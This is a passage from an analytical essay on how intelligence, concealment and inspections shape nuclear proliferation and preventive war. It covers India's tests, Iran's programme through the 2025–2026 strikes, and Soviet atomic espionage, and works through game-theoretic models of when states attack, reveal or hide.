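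India had also surprised the Americans with its 1974 test, before any such disclosure. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, a State Department bureau had predicted two years earlier that India could prepare an underground test undetected. But the surprise is weak evidence of Indian skill at concealment, because the Nixon administration gave the subject low priority and its intelligence agencies produced less analysis of it in the 20 months before the test.

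The disclosure probably improved India's concealment, but nobody can show that this was decisive, because overworked or inattentive analysts might also have missed a poorly hidden test. Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, who collected many of the American documents, told AFP that the surprises of 1974 and 1998 were partly an American failure and partly an Indian success. The events of 1995 may also have misled the Americans about India's intentions, since analysts who had seen India pull back once may have found it easier to believe that it would do so again.

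### When states reveal or hide a rival's violations

In 1995 Washington also had to decide who else should see its evidence. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) examines this kind of choice. Exposing a state that breaks a rule can help others punish it, and it reassures states that keep the rule. But a neighbour that learns of a rival's weapons programme may want weapons for its own defence. States that discover many others are cheating may also conclude that cheating carries little disgrace.

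Their model has three states: an enforcer, a possible violator and a bystander. The violator decides whether to start a weapons programme, which the enforcer can see but the bystander cannot. The enforcer, which may have strong or weak means of punishment, then reveals the programme or hides it. Hiding it slightly lowers the enforcer's payoff. If the enforcer reveals the programme, the violator can give it up and escape punishment, or continue and be punished. Finally, the bystander decides whether to build weapons too.

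The enforcer hides the programme only if the violator would not give it up and the bystander would build weapons if, and only if, it learned of the programme. Otherwise, the enforcer reveals it.

To see why silence can work, suppose for illustration that the bystander values each state that obeys the rule, itself included, at 1, a bomb of its own at 0.6, and the security of matching an armed violator at 1. Building a bomb gives the bystander 1.6 whether or not the violator has one. Abstaining gives it 2 if the violator has no bomb and 1 if the violator has one. The bystander therefore abstains as long as it thinks the chance of a violation is below 0.4.

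Suppose that 30 of every 100 possible violators start a programme, and that the enforcer can stop half of them. It exposes those 15 and says nothing about the other 15. The bystander hears nothing in 85 cases, and 15 of those involve a hidden programme. When it hears nothing, the chance of a violation is therefore 0.18, so it does not build weapons. If 70 in 100 started programmes, the bystander would hear nothing in 65 cases, and 35 of those would involve a hidden programme. The chance of a violation would then be 0.54, and the bystander would build weapons anyway.

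Hiding can therefore work only if the bystander is fairly trusting, and Carnegie and Carson expect that trust to fade as the bystander sees other evidence. If a monitor had to report everything it found, the bystander could believe its silence again, but the reports would also expose programmes that nobody could stop.

They tested the argument on 13 cases from after 1967, mainly with declassified American documents. By their count, the United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, and publicised what it knew in the other eight cases. On Israel, Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." After India's 1974 explosion, American officials privately expected India to build weapons but avoided public criticism, because they saw little chance of changing India's course and feared that other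 states would follow it. Pakistan is a weaker test, because exposure would also have triggered sanctions against an important American partner.

Their India study covers 1974 and its aftermath, and the events of 1995 don't fit neatly into either category. Washington shared its concerns with other governments, which they would count as publicity, but tried to keep the story out of the newspapers. That makes sense if officials thought they could still dissuade Rao and feared how Pakistan would react if the news became public. Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first tests of 1998, so the fear was reasonable.

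The model assumes that the enforcer detects every violation, so it leaves out what a violator might learn about avoiding detection. States often want to reveal violations but fear exposing how they found out, a related problem that Carnegie and Carson (2019) examine in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They suggest that a properly equipped international organisation could act on the intelligence while protecting it. No such body could inspect Pokhran, because India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

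### Using the evidence now or saving it

A photograph is more persuasive than a bare accusation, which is easy to deny, but it also shows the rival what to hide. Whether to show it depends partly on how likely the rival is to try again.

Suppose that a warning with a photograph stops a test with probability 0.8, and a warning without one stops it with probability 0.4. Showing the photograph lowers the chance of spotting a second attempt from 0.9 to 0.3, and a test that nobody spots goes ahead. If a second attempt is certain, showing the photograph the first time leaves a 0.19 chance that the rival never tests (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8), while saving it for the second attempt leaves a 0.29 chance (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the probability of a second attempt is only 0.5, showing the photograph the first time is better, with a 0.50 chance that the rival never tests, compared with 0.34.

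Delaying a test also has value. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was still being negotiated in December 1995, and an Indian test then might have disrupted the talks. By May 1998, 149 states had signed the treaty, according to a White House (1998) briefing.

### When hiding pays

In the worked game, the spied-on state, B, gets 0.3 at every known level of precision, so it gains nothing from concealment that A knows about. Secretly misleading the spy can help B, but only if B has not armed. If B secretly cut the precision from 0.9 to 0.6 while A still trusted the reports, an unarmed B would get the large offer more often because of false alarms, and its payoff would rise to 0.37. An armed B would still get 0.3. The game can therefore explain why Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, but not why India hid its preparations.

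One reason is that the game includes only the rivals. India was not arming against the United States, which wanted it not to test. India had to hide the work from Washington, but the finished tests would show its rivals, China and Pakistan, what it could do.

Outside pressure changes B's incentives in the game. Suppose that other powers can make B abandon a weapon if they discover it before it is finished, that B can prove its strength by testing a finished one, and that the spy raises no false alarms. B gets 0.2 if it stays unarmed. If it arms and escapes detection, it gets 0.5 minus the 0.2 cost of arming, or 0.3. If the spy catches it, B gets only the small offer of 0.2, which the cost of arming reduces to zero.

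If the chance of detection is 0.9, arming is worth only 0.03, so B stays unarmed. If concealment cuts that chance to 0.1, arming is worth 0.27, and B would give up as much as 0.07 for the concealment. The concealment needs to work only until the test. Clinton imposed sanctions after India's tests, but the sanctions could not undo the tests. India had to keep its secret for less than two months after Vajpayee took office, whereas Iraq would have had to keep one for years. No agreement forbade India to hide its work from satellites, while the American-Soviet arms treaties forbade their parties to do so.

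The threat of attack is another reason to hide, although India had less to fear from it than Iraq did. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, a target that builds a bomb gets an average payoff of 0.15 if the spy's precision is 0.95. If the target secretly cut the precision to 0.6 and the attacker did not notice, its average payoff would rise to 0.46.

That gain depends on surprise, because an attacker that knew its spy had become less reliable would change its behaviour. The Americans could have allowed for this in 1998, since they knew what they had shown India. Clark argues that after 1995 analysts should have recognised the risk of relying heavily on satellite pictures and treated India's assurances as a reason to look for evidence of a test.

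## Iran, 2002 to 2026: a closely watched programme that was attacked

Satellites, spies and international inspectors have watched Iran's nuclear programme for more than twenty years, whereas India had to keep its test preparations secret for only a few weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although American intelligence agencies did not believe that Iran was building a nuclear weapon.

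### Exposure and agreement, 2002 to 2015

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group exposed two secret sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to a few percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but the same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both. The discovery of an enrichment plant therefore shows that a state could make bomb material, but not whether it intends to.

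Iran let inspectors in and suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006. In late 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its work on weapons design in the autumn of 2003. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that after this estimate he could hardly justify bombing a weapons programme that his own agencies considered inactive. This supports the view that spying makes war less likely, since a reassuring report restrained a possible attacker.

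In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kg of it and to accept much closer inspection. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. If inspectors noticed a breach within weeks, other governments would still have months to respond.

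### The stolen archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about Iran's past weapons work. The burglary was a form of observation, since Israel wanted to know what Iran had done and had no need to copy its designs. The files described a project called Amad, which aimed to build five warheads and which Iran shut down in 2003.

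Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed the archive on television on 30 April. Eight days later President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Trump had attacked the agreement since his election campaign, so the archive probably helped him justify the withdrawal rather than causing it. Even so, evidence of 15-year-old work helped to discredit an agreement that let inspectors monitor Iran's current activities.

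The archive also identified people and helped inspectors find undeclared sites, where they detected traces of uranium. In his broadcast, Netanyahu named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had run Amad, and told viewers to remember the name. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh near Tehran in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel.

Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it also blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. It had already stopped the extra inspections the agreement required, and in 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and where it might install them.

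### What the agencies believed in June 2025

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The dispute was about whether Iran was trying to turn the uranium into a weapon, with little disagreement about the uranium itself.

On 31 May the IAEA reported that it had no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared weapons programme like the one Iran had run until 2003, but that it could not confirm that all of Iran's nuclear work was peaceful. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003.

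The Israeli military said on 13 June that Iran had recently made concrete progress on weapon components, and Netanyahu said a bomb might be a year or only months away. According to the Wall Street Journal, Israeli officials had shown the Americans evidence of research on an explosive triggering system, but the Americans did not think it proved Iran had decided to build a bomb.

The American and Israeli judgements differed partly because the Americans were asking whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb, while Netanyahu stressed how little time would remain if he did. Both sides could have agreed on every fact about the uranium and still disagreed about whether to wait.

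Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. When a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said.

### Knowing whether and knowing where

The Iranian case fits poorly with the claim that better spying restrains attackers, which the model by Jelnov and colleagues supports for very precise spies. In that model, the spy reports only whether a bomb exists, and a strike always destroys it. A real attacker also needs to know where to strike, and good information about targets can make war more attractive even when the evidence of a bomb is weak.

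In the example from Jelnov and colleagues, the attacker strikes if it thinks the chance of a bomb is above 0.53. If poor information about locations gives a strike only an even chance of destroying the bomb, the threshold rises to 0.70. Suppose instead that the attacker knows exactly which buildings and people to hit, so that a mistaken strike does it less harm and its payoff from one rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The threshold then falls to 0.36, and an attacker that believes the chance of a bomb is 0.45 will strike, which it would not have done before. The target might also respond to this greater danger by building less often, so precise targeting can deter arming as well as encourage attack.

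Israel's opening attack shows how much it knew about where its targets were. It killed several of Iran's most senior commanders and, according to the Israeli military, nine nuclear scientists and experts, some of them in their homes. Israeli agents had also smuggled drones into Iran in advance. None of this information could show whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb, but it made the attack easier and more likely to work.

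Knowing where a target is can also discourage an attack, depending on how vulnerable the target is. Israel knew where Fordow was, but also that its own bombs probably could not reach the centrifuges there, though American bombs could reach much deeper. Similarly, Kennedy held back in the Cuban missile crisis partly because the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile.

### What outsiders can still see

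Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported for Reuters that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Within days of the ceasefire, its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and Iran has not allowed inspectors into the bombed sites since.

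Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Khamenei, and nuclear facilities were also hit during the war, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), a report in the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to give the agency access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

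In the quarter to mid-November, inspectors reached only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews points out that this is not evidence of diversion. The estimate of 440.9 kg is for the stock on the day the first attack began and does not show how much is left or where it is.

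Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants. But satellites cannot measure uranium inside a tunnel or show whether scientists are designing a warhead in an ordinary laboratory.

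On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day. They have never seen the plant or confirmed its exact location. The attack therefore prevented an inspection that might have shown where the plant was and whether it held any uranium.

Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions have been met. It also cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran might reasonably worry about inspections, because a report on the location of the uranium would reassure other governments that Iran had not moved it but would also show an attacker where to aim. Saddam faced the same problem when inspectors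 investigated the units that protected him.

### A model of watching and waiting

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models a programme like Iran's, which takes years and can stall. In the model, state B tries to build a bomb while state A watches. The programme has an early stage, such as learning to enrich uranium, and a late stage, such as building a warhead.

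In each period, A either attacks or makes B an offer. If there is peace, B works on its programme and has a fixed chance of completing the stage it is in. It can also complete both stages in one period. A then either learns which stage B has reached or learns nothing. Reports are always correct in this model, so the quality of A's spying depends only on how often they arrive, which can be called the reporting rate.

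Because the programme costs B nothing and a bomb would win B better offers, B always works on the programme unless the two sides have made a deal. If the bomb would shift power enough to make war worthwhile, A attacks as soon as it learns that B is in the late stage. A tolerates a programme it knows is in the early stage.

When A has no reports, it has to estimate B's progress. Suppose B has a 0.3 chance of completing the early stage in any period and a 0.1 chance of completing the late one. A's estimate of the probability that B is in the late stage is 0.28 after one period without a report, 0.60 after three and 0.77 after five. A report that B is still in the early stage returns the estimate to zero. If the chance of completing the late stage were 0.5, the estimate would never exceed 0.43, because a state that had reached the late stage would probably have a bomb by now.

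A's patience therefore runs out after some number of silent periods, unless its suspicion never becomes strong enough to justify a war. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the model, describes four ways the game can unfold:

- B completes both stages quickly and surprises A with a bomb.
- A learns that B has reached the late stage and attacks, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.
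- A hears nothing for too long and attacks on suspicion. If B was still in the early stage, the war was a mistake.
- A hears nothing and prepares for war, but a report arrives in time that B is still in the early stage. The crisis passes and may later return, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s.

Two identical states with identical rivals may end up differently through luck alone, one with a bomb and the other in a war. A mistaken war here also differs from the kind Debs and Monteiro describe, because the state that A attacks really is trying to get a bomb and A is wrong only about how close it is.

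### Why better monitoring can help the builder

The next table uses the same chances of success, 0.3 and 0.1. Its figures follow from the model's rules, except that A's patience is fixed in advance, whereas A would choose it in the full model. In the cases the figures leave out, A attacks a programme that has reached the late stage.

| Reporting rate | A attacks after one silent period | A attacks after three silent periods | A never attacks on suspicion alone |
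|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bomb 0.03, mistaken war 0.68 | Bomb 0.14, mistaken war 0.29 | Bomb 0.53, no mistaken war |
| 0.5 | Bomb 0.05, mistaken war 0.54 | Bomb 0.14, mistaken war 0.09 | Bomb 0.18, no mistaken war |
| 0.9 | Bomb 0.08, mistaken war 0.19 | Bomb 0.11, mistaken war below 0.01 | Bomb 0.11, no mistaken war |

Better monitoring always makes a mistaken war less likely, but its effect on B's chance of getting the bomb depends on A's patience. If A never attacks on suspicion, more frequent reports let A catch B in the late stage more often, so B gets the bomb less often. If A attacks after one period without a report, more frequent reports make a bomb more likely. Without reports, this A would attack almost at once, but a report that B is still in the early stage prevents the attack and gives B another period to work.

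Better monitoring also usually makes A more patient, because A can expect a report soon. If the reporting rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and A became willing to wait three periods instead of one, the chance of a mistaken war would fall from 0.68 to 0.09, but the chance of a bomb would rise from 0.03 to 0.14.

This is why *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) warns that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. The warning applies when monitoring is poor and A is quick to attack. In other cases, Bas and Coe's simulations generally show that better monitoring makes a bomb less likely and war more likely, because A catches more programmes in the late stage. A also launches fewer mistaken attacks in these cases.

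In this model B always works on a bomb, so better monitoring changes its chance of success but not its decision to try. In reality programmes are expensive, and a better chance of finishing one could tempt a hesitant state to start. Sabotage that slows a programme can also backfire, because A may feel able to wait longer, and B may then get more chances to succeed than it lost.

Bas and Coe also tested the model against historical cases. Attacks occurred in about 6 percent of the cases where a programme seemed less than four years from success and in 1.9 percent of the others, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Rivals were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. This fits the theory, but even states that seemed close to a bomb were usually not attacked. Officials who favour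 an attack may also bias estimates of a programme's progress.

### How well the model fits Iran

Iran's earlier history resembles a crisis that passed. Bas and Coe judge from public sources that the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of a bomb from 2003 to early 2005. In 2005 American analysts revised their estimate and concluded that Iran would not have a bomb before 2010. Bas and Coe also count 2003 and 2005 as years when one or both countries seriously considered attacking, but they call this tentative because few documents are public.

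The model fits the events of June 2025 less well. Iran had nearly completed the enrichment stage in full view of inspectors, so a long silence was not what led Israel to attack. The uncertainty was about the next stage, where the model has a gap. In the model, B always presses on, but the American agencies believed that Iran had deliberately stopped short of a weapon. To A, a state that stays near a bomb without building one looks almost the same as a state secretly working on the late stage.

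The model also treats war as final. In their historical data, Bas and Coe assume that Iraq had to start again from the early stage after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Iran lost its plants but may have kept much of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years.

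Iran may therefore still be close to a bomb, but A now receives far fewer reports. In the table, if A attacks after three silent periods, the chance of a mistaken war is 0.09 when the reporting rate is 0.5 and 0.29 when it is 0.1. An attacker that relies on inspectors should therefore count losing them as a disadvantage of attacking. The war of February 2026 began after eight months in which inspectors could not check Iran's uranium stock, as the model would lead us to expect. But its first strikes killed the country's leader, which suggests the attackers had aims beyond the uranium.

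### Deals and the value of being watched

Coe's dissertation adds agreements to the model. B promises to stop, A pays it to do so, and A attacks if it catches B cheating. Such a deal is possible only if A would otherwise go to war, because avoiding a war gives the two sides something to share. Better monitoring makes cheating easier to catch and the deal easier to enforce. The dissertation calls better intelligence "unambiguously good" for the United States, even when there is no deal. Its own simulations do not fully support this, because in them a slight improvement in poor intelligence could make a bomb more likely, an effect the 2016 article warns of.

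For a programme in the late stage, B keeps the deal if the war costs that cheating might bring on outweigh what B might gain from it. Suppose a bomb would shift power by 0.3 and a war would cost the two sides a combined 0.1 in every period. If B has a 0.1 chance of finishing a bomb in any period, A needs at least a 0.22 chance of catching it. If B's chance of finishing is 0.3, A needs at least a 0.86 chance. Slowing a programme therefore makes up for weaker inspection. The 2015 agreement limited enrichment and also tightened inspection.

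In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, not in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the builder, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep working. Iran's history fits this loosely. The talks of 2003 to 2005 failed to stop enrichment, while the 2015 agreement, reached when Iran was a few months from having enough material for a bomb, allowed enrichment to continue.

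## Soviet atomic espionage, 1941 to 1949: spying that transfers the weapon

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, stole information to help the Soviet Union build its own, unlike the Israeli agents who took Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States used atomic bombs against Japan. This kind of theft shortens a rival's lead, which can give the rival a reason to attack before it loses that lead.

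### What the spies obtained

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The report reached Moscow in October. The historian David Holloway names John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five, as the source (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Soviet leaders did nothing with the report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material was so good that it might be a trap.

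Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Its scientific director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, read the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. By mid-1943 he was praising 237 stolen documents on plutonium and enriched uranium. But the project still had a low priority. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria pleading for more support, and Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

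The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who worked from 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Fuchs explained implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. He also passed on a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. At least three other people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow. Historians identified one of them, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). After the war Kurchatov followed the same route as the Manhattan Project, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history.

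### How much time the spying saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb program fall between several months and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr, citing Holloway, says the spying as a whole saved a year or two.

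Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. Before the German invasion, two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that about 10 kg of fissile material would be enough, roughly the figure in the MAUD report. Khariton later ran the Soviet weapons laboratory. In 1993, when intelligence veterans were claiming most of the credit for the bomb, he and a colleague, Smirnov, replied in *The Khariton version*, insisting that Soviet physicists were responsible for it. The physicists and the veterans were both defending their own reputations.

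The estimates also differ because a bomb needs material as well as a design, so a stolen design brings the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been ready after the material. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Assuming the plutonium would have been ready in 1949 anyway, the theft saved two years if Soviet designers would have needed until 1951 without Fuchs, but a few months if they would have finished their own design early in 1950.

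Other help came from Germany. Khariton's search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide there, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the first reactor. German scientists who worked in the Soviet Union also accelerated the programme, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025). These savings probably overlapped, so adding them up would overstate the total time saved.

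### What American analysts expected

The table shows when CIA analysts expected the first Soviet bomb to be ready. It is based on *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a study by a CIA historian.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
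| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 | |

British intelligence came closer, forecasting in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. The CIA's estimates office was so cut off from this work that on 20 September it again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

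The error came mainly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the known foreign sources of rich ore, and American analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys that showed little in the Soviet Union. But an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Its only plausible use was making uranium metal, and there was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore, so they kept their estimate.

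Steury writes that they also thought the shortage of ore cancelled out any advantage from stolen secrets. In July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, they still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

### When a rival's progress makes war rational

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) examines a state that has a new weapon while its rival is trying to get one. Both sides know that the rival is trying, as Washington knew of the Soviet effort in the 1940s, but nobody knows when it will succeed. Each year the rival has a probability λ of acquiring the weapon. Espionage raises λ, and so does the knowledge that the weapon works.

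Call the state with the weapon A and its rival B. They divide a stake worth 1 every year. The other symbols are:

- p is A's chance of winning a war now.
- p<sub>n</sub> is A's chance of winning once B has the weapon.
- c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war, which each pays in every year after the war starts.
- δ (delta) is the value today of a gain of 1 next year.

The appendix to Bas and Coe's 2016 article derives the condition for war by comparing what A can expect from fighting with the most it can expect from peace.

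If A fights now, it gets p − c<sub>A</sub> a year on average, which is worth (p − c<sub>A</sub>)/(1 − δ) today. If B gets the weapon first, power will not shift again, so no war follows. A then offers B just enough to prevent a war and keeps p<sub>n</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> a year.

Until then, B can try to buy peace, and the most it can give A is the whole stake every year. Call the value of this best possible peace V. A gets 1 this year. Next year, with probability λ, B has the weapon and A's future is worth (p<sub>n</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − δ). Otherwise A is in the same position as before, so its future is again worth V:

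V = 1 + δ[λ(p<sub>n</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ)V]

A attacks if war is worth more than V. Solving for V and rearranging gives the condition:

p − c<sub>A</sub> + [δλ/(1 − δ)] × (p − p<sub>n</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>) > 1

Suppose p is 0.8, p<sub>n</sub> is 0.4, both costs are 0.05 and δ is 0.95. War is then worth 15 to A, and a future in which B has the weapon is worth 9. If A waits a year before fighting, it gets the whole stake for that year instead of 0.75, a gain of 0.25. But with probability λ it loses 6 next year, which is worth 5.7 today. War is therefore rational if λ is above 0.25/5.7, or about 0.044.

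If λ is 0.03, B will need 33 years on average to get the weapon. Peace is worth 16 to A, so A does not attack. If theft raises λ to 0.10, the average wait falls to 10 years and the value of peace falls to 12.8, so A attacks. This is the same commitment problem, but with an uncertain date for the power shift.

War is possible only if the bracket in the condition is positive, meaning that the power shift exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. A larger λ therefore makes no difference if the weapon would change little or the war would be too destructive.

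### Detected and undetected theft

A does not know the real λ and has to act on an estimate. If theft raises λ to 0.10 but A still thinks it is 0.03, A keeps the peace and B gets the weapon much sooner. If A detects the theft, it attacks. A will also attack if it wrongly believes its secrets have leaked, even if B is decades from success.

With the same figures, B's future is worth 4.0 without theft. A theft that stays secret raises this to 7.2, but detection leads to war, which is worth 3.0 to B. Stealing is therefore worthwhile for B if the theft has a better than one in four chance of staying secret.

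Bas and Coe add that a state that discovers a spy can feed him false information, which slows the rival's programme and lowers the estimate of λ again. Beria's suspicions in 1941 show that even the fear of false information can cause delay. But this tactic works only if the state discovers the spy early enough. Fuchs had given away the implosion design by the end of the war, and nobody could take it back, just as with a stolen AI model today.

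B also has a reason to hide its progress. If A could see exactly when B was about to succeed, it would wait until then to attack, and B would never get the weapon. Suppose instead that A knows only that B will finish at some point in the next 40 years, with each year equally likely. The chance that B will finish in the coming year, if it hasn't already, starts at 0.025 and rises over time. A attacks once that chance passes 0.044, which first happens in the nineteenth year. B therefore has 18 years before A attacks, and a 45 percent chance of finishing in that time. If A thought B would finish within ten years, it would attack at once.

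### Why Truman did not attack

In June 1946 Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and being ready to "drop one on Stalin". Historians have found that senior officials in his administration seriously considered a preventive attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse to attack preventively was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive attack was widespread among post-war planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disapproved of striking first.

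Bas and Coe suggest that Truman's government held back from attacking partly because it thought it had time. American analysts saw almost no chance of a Soviet bomb before 1950 and only a small chance in 1951 or 1952. On the figures above, a state with these estimates should wait until the first year when it puts the chance above 4.4 percent, and then attack. By then the Soviet Union already had the bomb. In this reading, the theft helped keep the peace because the Americans underestimated it.

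The dates support only part of this explanation. If the spies saved one or two years, the Soviet test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still well before mid-1953. Because of the uranium error, the test would have surprised the Americans even without Fuchs's help. The 1950 estimate also suggests that learning of the theft earlier would not have changed the CIA's forecast much.

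Other historians explain Truman's restraint by the cost of a war. The United States had demobilised most of its army, Soviet forces could have overrun Western Europe in reply, and Washington did not know where to find the Soviet nuclear plants. It also had very few bombs, only 13 in the middle of 1947. In the model, these weaknesses raise A's cost of war or lower its chance of winning, and both changes raise the λ at which war becomes rational:

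| | War is rational if λ is above |
|---|---|
| Figures used above | 0.044 |
| A's cost of war is 0.2, not 0.05 | 0.14 |
| A's chance of winning now is 0.6, not 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Both changes | No level of λ |

With either change, a λ of 0.10 would not lead to war even if A knew about the theft.

Bas and Coe reply that the United States chose to be unready. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it greatly strengthened its forces in two years, and it could have done the same in 1946 if it had expected a Soviet bomb by 1949. The small stockpile was also partly a choice. Michael Gordin, a historian whom they cite, considers unreadiness the main reason the United States did not attack, but he agrees that the forecast of a distant Soviet bomb also discouraged it.

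Moral objection is harder to rule out as the reason the United States did not attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, calls American aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason, although Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill saw the logic of acting while the monopoly lasted. In the model, a moral objection works like a higher cost of war, and if A's cost were 0.35 or more, no λ would justify an attack. Bas and Coe say that their model cannot settle whether such costs were enough by themselves to prevent one. A government can also heed moral doubts more easily when it believes it has years before its rival gets the weapon.

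Events after the forecast failed are a better test of how much it mattered. The United States knew from September 1949 that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. Bas and Coe treat the first Soviet test as the moment when power shifted, although the United States could still have attacked before the Soviet arsenal grew. It did not, which suggests that the likely toll of war, or principle, mattered more than the forecast. President Johnson also decided against attacking China in 1964, when American satellites showed it preparing its first test, even though China was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This comparison is only suggestive, because a Chinese bomb would have changed less.

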